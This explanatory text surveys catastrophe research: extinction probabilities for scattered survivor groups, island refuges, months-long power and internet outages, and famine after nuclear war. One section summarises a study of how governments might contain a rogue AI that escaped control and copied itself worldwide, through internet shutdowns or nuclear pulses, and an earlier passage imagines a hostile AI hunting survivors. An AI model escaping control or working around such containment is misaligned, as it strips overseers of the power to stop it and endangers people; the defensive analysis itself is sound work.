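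| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

Large groups look dangerous here only because p is 99% in every row. A group of a million would include many more farmers and doctors than a group of a thousand, and Rodriguez finds it implausible that the larger group would have a 99% chance of dying out. In her worst case, 800,000 people survive, and the highest values of p she thinks reasonable are 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. At those values, eighty groups of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of all dying out, and eight groups of 100,000 would have a 17% chance.

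When p is close to 100%, small changes in it have a large effect on the result. For 800 groups, raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to 45%, and raising it to 99.99% makes extinction 92% likely. Nobody knows enough about life after a collapse to tell a 99% chance of failure from a 99.9% chance. The calculation is good evidence that extinction requires almost every group to be almost certain to fail, but it can't provide a reliable probability of extinction.

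The result also depends on how many people the calculation starts with. For the first two catastrophes, Rodriguez applies it to 4 billion and 800 million survivors, although she expects hunger and violence to kill a great many of them first, an inconsistency that one of her readers noticed. At the low end of her range for the nuclear war, only 200,000 people might be left. If they lived in 200 groups of 1,000, the chance of extinction would be 13% if each group had a 99% chance of failure, and less than one in a billion if each had a 90% chance.

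### When groups fail together

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the groups fail for separate reasons. Rodriguez thinks this is a fairly good assumption for scattered people with little transport, because a poisoned well or a local epidemic won't harm a group a thousand kilometres away. But a nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and survivors everywhere might feel the same shock and distrust. She acknowledges that correlated failures would make her figures too low.

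A simple way to include correlated failure is to add a common cause that kills every group with probability c. If it doesn't happen, the groups face their separate risks as before:

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × p^n

For the 800 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 0.03% without the common cause. If c is 5%, the common cause raises it to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or just over 5%. Doubling the number of groups makes the second term almost vanish, but the total is still about 5%, because the chance of extinction can't fall below c however many groups there are.

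A shared cause of failure can be dangerous even if it kills nobody directly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unusually long winter that raises each group's chance of failure from 99% to 99.9%. The chance that all 800 groups fail rises from 0.03% to about 4.5%, and almost all of that comes from the long winter.

If millions of people survive in many places, separate local disasters are very unlikely to kill them all. Extinction would need a cause that affects every group or seeks out survivors. One of Rodriguez's readers expected the risk of extinction from war to come mainly from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt people down, even in bunkers. A hostile AI might also be able to search for survivors everywhere.

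### Hunger, war and slower routes to extinction

Well-equipped people have starved in places where others lived comfortably. Rodriguez takes several examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did, for example by finding seals' breathing holes in the ice. Men on the Burke and Wills expedition died similarly in Australia because they did not know how local people prepared nardoo, a desert plant that gradually depletes the body's vitamin B1 if eaten without the right treatment.

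Rodriguez found almost all the knowledge these explorers lacked in a best-selling survival handbook, and her survivors would also have knives, lighters, plastic sheets and fishing rods. But reading about seal hunting is very different from catching a seal. A better answer is that many survivors would be farmers on their own land who, like the Inuit and unlike Franklin's men, would already know how to live there. This answer is less convincing after a nuclear war, because a farmer's experience may be of little use if the climate suddenly changes.

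War among the survivors is another danger. Rodriguez expects most fighting to end once there is enough food for everyone still alive, since fighting would then be riskier than sharing. Several readers thought this too optimistic. People also fight for power or revenge, or because they fear a neighbour will attack first, and the survivors of a war that killed billions would have many deaths to avenge. Even so, fighters with rifles seem unlikely to be able to reach every group on every continent.

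Nuclear and biological weapons would be more dangerous. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use them on a large scale, though she worries about a case where all the survivors have crowded into one region, such as Australia. Michael Aird, who commented on the analysis, was less confident because survivors might regain the ability to use such weapons before they restored treaties or reliable governments. He also suggested that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups would still have working weapons.

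Aird also objected, more broadly, that Rodriguez asks only whether a collapse would lead "fairly directly" to extinction. She doesn't account for a second, separate catastrophe, or for centuries of stagnation that eventually end in extinction. He worried more about these slower routes, and about the possibility that people would survive but never recover, or would rebuild under a permanently bad regime.

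The slower routes matter because a small population could remain vulnerable long after the first generation. If it had a 1% chance of dying out every decade, it would have about a 40% chance of dying out within 500 years. Hanson thought that 100 survivors might need as long as 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity, though the risk per decade would fall over that time as people multiplied and spread out.

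### Island refuges

Distance can protect people from a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone elsewhere, so researchers have studied islands closely. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied 38 island countries. From each country's current food production per person, they subtracted the losses that a model predicts for a very severe nuclear winter, in which 150 million metric tons of soot reach the stratosphere. Five countries would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough to maintain body weight.

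| Country | Food produced per person per day (kilocalories) | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These are preliminary figures, and Boyd and Wilson revised some of their results slightly before publication. The figures also depend on farmers still having fuel and people sharing the food fairly.

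Food was one of 13 criteria. The others were energy, manufacturing, infrastructure, communications, access to trading partners, population, defence, health security, education, political stability, social cohesion and social capital, which covers matters such as equality and crime. Australia came first on a rough average of the rankings for each criterion, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The same three countries led the pair's earlier index of refuges from extreme pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1.

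Most of these criteria concern the survival of an advanced society, which is much harder to preserve than the species. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry, but their people might keep feeding themselves in traditional ways. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Boyd and Wilson expected "pockets of survivors around the planet" even in the most severe scenario. So humanity would probably not depend on these five countries alone.

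Even the best refuges have serious weaknesses. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and moves almost all its food by road, so if fuel imports stopped, people could go hungry while food sat on farms. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, infrastructure failures and pandemics, and found no country that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. Isolation has mixed effects. Island countries had about a third as many excess deaths per person as other countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, but many of them depend on imported fuel and medicine.

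In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green cite earlier researchers who concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for a refuge to make a difference. After a smaller catastrophe, plenty of people would survive elsewhere, and a large enough one would kill the people in the refuge too. An island would save the species only if whatever killed everyone else did not reach it. Distance might keep out infected travellers or the worst of the cold, but it would help much less against an enemy that could cross the sea.

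## What would happen if the power or the internet went down for months?

Infrastructure loss is a failure of electricity, and of the industry that depends on it, across much or all of the world for months or longer. It would kill few people directly, and most deaths would come later, because electricity pumps water, keeps medicines cold and runs the factories that make fertilizer. Nothing on this scale has happened, so the evidence comes from shorter or more local blackouts and from models of farming and food supply.

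### From the first hours to the second harvest

The power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, and stayed off for around ten hours. Offshore Technology reported that airlines grounded planes, public transport stopped, shops and Spanish oil refineries closed, and hospitals suspended routine work. Eight people reportedly died, including three members of a family in a small town in Galicia. The oldest, aged 81, needed a ventilator, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, and the family used a petrol generator, whose fumes apparently killed all three.

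The true toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compares deaths that week with the number expected from the temperature, holidays and earlier trends. Spain had about 167 extra deaths (plausible range 28 to 300) in the two days after the blackout, and the rise was clearest among women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear increase.

A ten-hour blackout mostly threatens people who are already frail, but a longer one threatens everyone. The times below are rough estimates for a modern city that gets no outside help.

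| What fails | When it fails | When it begins to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment at home | At once, or when batteries run down | Within hours |
| Piped water | Within hours or days, as tanks drain | After about three days without water; after a week or more from dirty water |
| Fuel pumps | At once, except at stations with generators | Within about a week, as generators at hospitals and waterworks run dry |
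| Refrigeration | Within hours for fridges and about two days for freezers | Within weeks, as insulin and other medicines spoil or run out |
| Card payments and cash machines | Within hours | Indirectly, when people can't buy food or medicine |
| Food deliveries | Within days or weeks, as trucks run out of fuel | After one to two months, from starvation |
| Fertilizer production | At once | After the next harvest |
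| Harvests | Within a year, and more severely from the second year | Once stored grain runs out |

*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* gives a similar order for blackouts in general, with problems appearing first in transport, telecommunications and water, and later in supply chains.

These failures make one another worse. A filling station needs electricity to lift petrol out of its underground tanks, a hospital's generator needs a truck to bring it diesel, and a refinery needs power to make more of either fuel. When a factory burns down, its customers can look for another supplier, but a blackout stops several parts of a supply chain at once (Ivanov, 2022, *Blackout and supply chains*), so there may be no other supplier.

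Venezuela's blackouts of 2019 show how fast this can happen. Salas (2019) reported from the state of Zulia that most filling stations closed in a large outage because only 71 had generators, and even those had to be switched off for an hour in every four. Some drivers queued for 20 hours. Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019) reported that people in Maracaibo, the state capital, stayed calm for about the first 50 hours of the March blackout. Neighbours cooked their meat together before it could rot, and some shops gave away milk and vegetables. Shops with working card readers had huge queues. Then food and water began to run out, and looting started. Caracas Chronicles' *Can't Even Buy an Egg* (2019) reported in August that looters had sacked more than 600 stores. By then, a day's wage in the state would not buy one egg, in large part because of hyperinflation that had begun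 well before the blackouts.

Even short, planned power cuts disrupt refrigeration and irrigation. South Africa's power company has rationed electricity by switching off one area after another. *Risk factors threatening the sustainability of crop farming in South Africa* describes the resulting damage to chilled produce, orchards and poultry farms. It also reports that generators cost too much to run for long.

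Puerto Rico is a better guide to an outage that lasts for months. Hurricane María destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and communications and internet access were down for months, according to *Food supply chain resilience model for critical infrastructure collapses*. The island imported about 85% of its food. The government's official estimate is that 2,975 more people died over the following six months than normal, which is less than 0.1% of the population of about 3.3 million. That estimate includes deaths from the storm itself. Ships and aircraft kept bringing food, fuel and generators from the mainland, but there would be no outside help like this after a worldwide failure.

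### What could cut the power for so long?

How long a blackout lasts depends mainly on whether equipment breaks or only switches off. The most important equipment is the high-voltage transformer, a house-sized machine that lets electricity travel long distances. Manufacturers build most of them to order. According to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of research and congressional evidence, an American buyer would wait one to two years for a domestic transformer and nearly three for a foreign one. The federal energy regulator has identified 30 of these transformers as critical, and losing certain combinations of nine could black out the country from coast to coast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, introduces a recent New York Times Magazine article with the same worry, that a blackout could last years if enough ageing transformers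 failed.

**Solar storms.** The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives electric currents through long power lines and into transformers, which may overheat. A storm in March 1989 brought down Quebec's grid in 93 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours. The fast collapse probably saved the transformers by stopping the current before they could overheat.

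A geomagnetic storm in 1921 was about ten times as intense as the one in 1989, and the largest on record came in 1859. One estimate puts the chance of another storm like the 1859 one at 12% per decade, or about 64% over eighty years.

Experts disagree about how much damage a severe solar storm would do. The engineer John Kappenman calculated that a repeat of the 1921 storm could damage or destroy more than 300 American transformers and leave 130 million people without power. A report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a storm like that of 1859 would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. NERC, through which the American power industry sets its own reliability standards, expects only brief instability. It objects that outsiders can't check Kappenman's private computer code, but its own model had not been validated against past storms.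 *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* says the dispute is over whether a storm could cause a long outage, and treats the economic damage from such an outage as uncontroversial.

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere harms nobody on the ground directly, but its gamma rays create an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse, called E1, can destroy electronics. A slower part, E3, drives currents into transformers much as a solar storm does. In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but the islands kept their power. Equipment at the time had no microchips. A commission set up by the US Congress later exposed modern industrial control computers to a simulated pulse, and every system failed.

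Three studies of E3 reached incompatible conclusions. A 1991 study predicted little damage to the American grid, a 2010 study found that a single explosion would bring down the entire grid, and a 2017 study funded by the power industry predicted the loss of only a few scattered transformers. According to the 2019 review, readers tend to choose among them based on which institution they trust.

**Cyberattacks and pandemics.** Attackers could try to switch off many grids at once or damage the machines that grid computers control. Known attacks have been much more limited. In Ukraine in 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours. AI may make large attacks easier, but an attacker would still have to get into many separately run systems. A pandemic could do similar damage by making people too frightened to go to work, leaving nobody to maintain the power stations. Jehn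 and colleagues include this possibility, though the disease would have to be far deadlier than COVID-19.

Most of these causes would probably affect only part of the world. A nuclear pulse would mainly affect the countries at war and their neighbours, and only a very strong solar storm would threaten grids across several continents. A global loss of power is therefore a worst case. But countries that kept power would still suffer if they relied on countries that lost it for fertilizer, fuel or medicine.

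### Farming without industry

Crops would still grow after infrastructure loss, because the fields, rain and sunlight would be unharmed. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would yield. These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat.

The team divided the world's farmland into a grid of cells about nine kilometres across. For each cell they collected the crop yield, the amounts of nitrogen and pesticide, the share of land under irrigation, the climate and the soil, and used the type of ploughing to judge whether farmers had machinery. They then fitted an equation of this form to each crop:

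ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures how strongly yields vary with it when the others stay the same. The logarithm on the left means that losing an input lowers the yield by a percentage, so the highest-yielding fields lose the most grain. The team fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and checked it against the other 20%. They then entered the smaller inputs farmers would have after a catastrophe.

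Phase 1 is the first year, when farmers could still use what is in storage. Farms burn about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, and the world's tanks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel, so tractors could keep working for roughly a year. Fertilizer would run short much sooner, because the surplus from one year's production covers only about 12% of the nitrogen farmers normally use. The team assumed a similar share for pesticides. Irrigation that depends on powered pumps would stop at once. People would slaughter most farm animals for food and keep those that can pull a plough.

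In phase 2, from the second year, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone. Oxen do the ploughing, and their manure is the only added nitrogen. The team assumed one animal for every five hectares, which provides about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. Today, factories supply roughly ten times as much for an average hectare of cropland.

| Crop | Fall in yield, phase 1 | Fall in yield, phase 2 |
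|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall when the machinery stops. Most of the loss in rice yields comes in the first year.

The regions with the most industrial farming lose the most. In phase 2, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by about 44% in Europe and South America. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Asia's average loss over the two phases is 32%. Africa's is about 26%, with little change between the phases, because many African farmers use few industrial inputs. Many of these farms already produce very little, so low losses do not mean plentiful food.

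The real losses could well be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues compared places that farm in different ways today, and nobody has watched a region lose its industry. A farmer in Iowa who suddenly loses a tractor has none of the tools, seeds or skills of someone who has always ploughed with oxen, and most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. The model leaves out seeds and skills because the team had no worldwide data on them. An earlier estimate, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, put the fall at 60%. The equation also gives at least one odd result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. The team treated any predicted increase as no change.

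Even if harvests fell by 48%, the food supply might fall by less, because people could eat the corn and soybeans themselves, much of which farmers now feed to animals. They would also have the first year to build carts, train draft animals and change what they plant. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that up to 40% of staple crops could be lost if trade and farm supplies broke down. An older analysis, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole et al., 2016), concluded that methods that need no industry could feed everyone several times over. But that calculation covers only what is physically possible, and frightened people would have to organize the work within months, without telephones.

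### Getting food to the people who need it

The first mass deaths would probably come while the world still had plenty of grain. Moersdorf and colleagues cite estimates that global food reserves would last four to seven months, but much of that food sits in silos far from cities. Their model assumes that farmers can still get supplies and that some food still reaches consumers.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption with a system-dynamics model that links five systems: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce. In this type of model, a shortage in one system reduces what the others can do, which may make the original shortage worse. For instance, if trucks have no diesel, workers go hungry, and fewer of them turn up to repair the grid that refineries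 need to make more diesel.

The team tested the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and judged that it predicted their effects well. They then applied it to two imaginary disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack badly damages the grid, but engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. People eat much less, though there would probably be enough calories for everyone if the country shared its food fairly. In the second, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse hits most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could cause a famine.

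The Venezuelan test is useful but easier than the second scenario. The worst blackout there lasted about a week in most places, and foreign trade continued. A model can reproduce a week of failing deliveries and still be wrong about the tenth month, when workers might have fled or died. Fair sharing is also a lot to assume, since the looting in Maracaibo began after about two days. It still seems broadly right that the length of the outage matters enormously, and that hardship becomes famine somewhere between a few months and a year.

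Food is the hardest need to meet. In *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) found that survivors could arrange water, sanitation, shelter and basic medical care for nearly everyone without industry. Denkenberger also co-wrote the studies by Moersdorf, Blouin and Wescombe. All four studies come from researchers around the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that works on preparing for such disasters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

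### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known figure for deaths in a long blackout has no published calculation behind it. In *The EMP Threat*, a statement submitted to a House hearing in May 2015, Peter Vincent Pry (2015) wrote that a great solar storm or a nuclear pulse could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Pry had worked for the congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses.

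Two months later a senator asked R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, what would happen if the grid were down for a year or two. Woolsey cited two estimates of how many Americans would die within about a year, two-thirds and 90%, according to Power Magazine's *Expert* (2015). He said the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly.

The 2019 review of threats to the grid found no published model behind the 90% claim and could not confirm an original source. The commission's chairman had expressed similar fears in testimony but had not estimated the number of deaths.

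A tenth of the American population in 2015 was about 32 million people, roughly the country's population in 1860. The claim therefore implies that the United States without electricity could support only about as many people as it did before electricity was introduced. Moersdorf and colleagues' results don't support that. They expect North American harvests to fall by about half, and the region exports a lot of grain and feeds even more to animals.

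For 90% of Americans to die, most would have to die because water and food didn't reach them, even though large amounts of food remained in the countryside. Many people could die this way, since only one or two Americans in a hundred work in farming and cities would be desperate within days. A year without power or foreign help could plausibly kill tens of millions, but nobody has shown why the share should be 90% instead of 10% or 50%. Even if 90% were right, the dead would be about 4% of humanity.

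### Losing only the internet

If the internet failed but the power stayed on, pumps, fridges and tractors would still work, so people would have much more time to adapt. The danger would come from the failure of systems that use the internet to coordinate. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, lists finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the industrial controls of critical infrastructure. A supermarket chain might have food in its warehouse but no orders from its shops, no way to take card payments and no contact with its drivers. If grid operators also lost contact with their power stations, the internet failure could cause a blackout.

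Governments have often cut off their own people's internet access, and these shutdowns provide some evidence of what a long outage would do. Egypt's government took almost the whole country offline for about five days in January and February 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. India cut internet access in Kashmir in August 2019, and slow mobile internet did not begin to return until January 2020. Kashmiri businesses lost a lot of money, and doctors and patients struggled to get information, but there was no famine. People could still use cash, and trucks still came in from the rest of India.

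Accidents can have similar effects. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable, and repairs took about five weeks. That July, a fault at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services.

In each of these cases, banks, suppliers and engineers elsewhere still had the internet. The shutdowns show that a few million people can live without it for months if the world around them functions. Nobody knows how well the world's food trade would work if every shipping company and bank lost the internet on the same day. Firms could go back to paper and radio, but many no longer have the forms, staff or local stocks to do so quickly.

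A worldwide shutdown would also be very hard to cause. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to attempt it.

- **Routing.** The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. They use a system called the border gateway protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest "Tier 1" networks withdrew their routes at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, there is no official list of them, and automatic safeguards might reverse the change.
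- **Names.** The domain name system turns the name of a website into a numerical address. At its top are 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run, nine of them American. Shutting these down would not work immediately, because other computers keep copies of the records. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day, though anyone who knew the numerical addresses could still use them.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data that crosses between continents, and networks meet in buildings called exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

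### Pulling the plug on a rogue AI

Vermeer studied these methods because governments might want to use them against an AI that had escaped human control, copied itself around the world and begun to threaten humanity. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people propose such drastic measures without considering how well they would work or whether they would create as many problems as they solved.

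The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer thinks the attack on domain names might be the easiest of the three methods, since most of the root servers' operators are American and the others are in allied countries. It could also be the least useful, because domain names exist for people's convenience and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. The AI might also find new routes through smaller networks if the largest ones went offline.

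Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it from every infected computer and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer expects that an unprepared shutdown would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long.

The more extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. This would take many more weapons than popular accounts suggest. The 2019 review of the grid says one explosion could cover half the continental United States, but most of that area would receive a weak pulse. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse, above 75% of the maximum, would reach only about 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. Covering the continental United States with pulses that strong would take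 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

It is also unclear whether the pulse would disable the computers. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks there is probably no way to find out without setting off a real pulse. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might damage the grid more reliably than the computers. That could deprive the AI of electricity, but it would also cut power to hospitals and waterworks. If the AI had shielded machines or backup copies, humanity might cripple itself without stopping the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

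Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable and that none of the methods he examined is likely to be reliable. He also considers special AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but regards them as speculative and risky. The paper covers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut power to those data centres alone, which would do much less harm. Governments would also have more choices if they had planned together in advance.

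### Why so many deaths would still leave survivors

Losing power or the internet for months would do the most harm to the people who depend most on industry, and a large part of humanity depends on it very little. About 700 million people have no electricity at home today. Many of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers plant their own seed and plough with animals or by hand, so they could keep growing crops during a blackout. They would lose medicines, tools and any food they buy from abroad, and some would have to deal with hungry people leaving the cities.

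A power failure would hit cities from São Paulo to Seoul together, but it would do much less harm to a village in the Ethiopian highlands, so it probably wouldn't affect everyone severely enough to cause extinction. Even if harvests fell by 60%, the remaining 40% would feed far more than a few hundred million people. If transport failed so badly that nine in ten people starved, the survivors would still have most of the world's buildings, books and metal. The damage would also stop spreading at some point, since a solar storm ends within days and broken transformers and cables can't pursue survivors.

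Losing only the internet should kill far fewer people than losing power, since farms, pumps and trucks could still run. At worst, it would cause food distribution or the grid to fail, and then the same limits would apply.

The cause of a blackout could be more dangerous than the blackout itself. A pandemic deadly enough to leave power stations without workers would also reach villages that never had electricity, and nuclear-armed states short of food might go to war. If smoke from burning cities then dimmed the sun, even farmers who don't use electricity would lose their harvests.

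## How many people would survive a nuclear war?

About 1 billion people would still be alive two years after the worst nuclear war that researchers have modelled in detail, and several billion would survive smaller wars. Most of the victims would live far from any explosion and starve because smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and ruined their harvests. The size of the famine therefore depends on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the air, which scientists have debated since the 1980s.

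Nuclear winter means years of cold and dim sunlight after soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of metric tons.

### From the explosions to the failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of the flames, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that sucks in air from every side and drives a column of hot smoke upward. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, these fires can give off many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains.

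How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, contains nearly all the clouds and rain, and rain washes soot out of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere begins above that, at roughly 10 to 17 kilometres depending on place and season. Rain doesn't form there, so soot can stay for years.

Smoke that stops just below the stratosphere may still reach it, because black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way, spread around the world and lasted for many months. Those fires lifted at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, far too little to harm crops.

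After a large war, the soot would spread over the whole planet and dim the sun even in countries outside the fighting. With 150 Tg in the stratosphere, farmland would lose up to 130 watts of sunlight per square metre, which is most of what it normally gets. The average temperature on farmland would fall by almost 15°C within two years. For comparison, during the last ice age the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler than it is today. Less rain would fall, and the cold would last more than ten years. Crops grow slowly in cold weather, so many would not ripen before the next frost killed them.

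### The famine after six possible wars

In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published the best-known estimates of how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The team used a climate model to simulate sunlight, temperature and rain around the world after the war. They fed the results into a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and into a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else there got no food.

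| Soot (Tg) | Weapons used | Power of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Left alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 5.7 billion |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
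| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.0 billion |

The last column subtracts both kinds of death from 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study. The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

Several of the study's assumptions make the famine worse than it might be. The team assumed that all international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, and nobody builds greenhouses or finds new kinds of food. They did allow for some adaptation, with half the grain now fed to farm animals going to people instead. Eating all the food that households now throw away would save another 260 million people in the worst war.

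Other assumptions are too optimistic, such as that farmers would still have their usual fuel, fertilizer and machinery, and that neither radiation nor ultraviolet light would damage the crops. The strangest assumption is that each country would feed as many people as it can and give the rest nothing. If each country instead divided its food equally among its people after the 150 Tg war, people in most countries would get less energy than a body uses at rest, and nearly everyone in those countries would eventually die. In practice, farmers would feed their families first, people with guns would take what they could, and some food would go to people who would live a few months longer but still die.

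In principle, the smaller wars would leave enough food for almost everyone. Even at 47 Tg, the world would grow enough to feed all its people if they ate the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food fairly across borders. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row would therefore come as much from a failure to share as from the cold. At 150 Tg, there would be too little food for everyone, however it was shared.

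### The billion survivors of the worst war

The arithmetic for the largest war, in millions, is:

6,700 − 360 − 5,341 = 999

This probably counts some of the dead twice, because Xia's team did not subtract the people killed by the bombs before working out how many would go without food. The remaining food could feed 6,700 − 5,341 = 1,359 million people. Most of the direct deaths would be in countries where almost everyone would have starved anyway, so they should not reduce the number of survivors by much. On the study's assumptions, between 1 billion and 1.36 billion people would survive, and the number is probably closer to the higher figure.

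A billion people is about as many as were alive in 1800, and a million times the 1,000 at the top of the range for a minimum viable population. The survivors would face terrible hardship, but there would be enough of them to find partners and have children.

The survivors would be spread unevenly. Food supplies would fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, although even 1% of the normal American supply could feed a few million people. India, which is not attacked in this scenario, would lose 65% of its food supply, and the rest could keep a few hundred million people alive. Most other survivors would live in the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere, where the cold would be less severe.

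Australia and New Zealand would do best for their size, as Boyd and Wilson also found in their study of island refuges. But the Australian result depends heavily on wheat, which would provide almost half the country's calories once trade stopped. The model simulates only spring wheat, which does well in a cooler Australia. Both countries would probably also receive many hungry refugees from Asia.

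### The dispute over soot

Almost everyone who has studied the question agrees that 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere would be a catastrophe. The argument is over whether a war could put anything like that much there. The amount is the result of a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × fuel in each × share that burns × share of burned fuel that turns into soot × share of soot that escapes the rain

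Suppose 350,000 people live in the area that burns, with 11 metric tons of fuel for each of them, including buildings, furniture and cars. That makes 3.85 million tons of fuel. If all of it burns, 2% of it turns into soot and 80% of the soot escapes the rain, each fire puts about 0.06 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, and 100 fires put up about 6 Tg. If only half the fuel burns, 1% of that turns into soot and 6% of the soot escapes the rain, the same 100 fires put up about 0.12 Tg, roughly 50 times less. None of these changes is absurd, which is why two competent teams can get such different answers.

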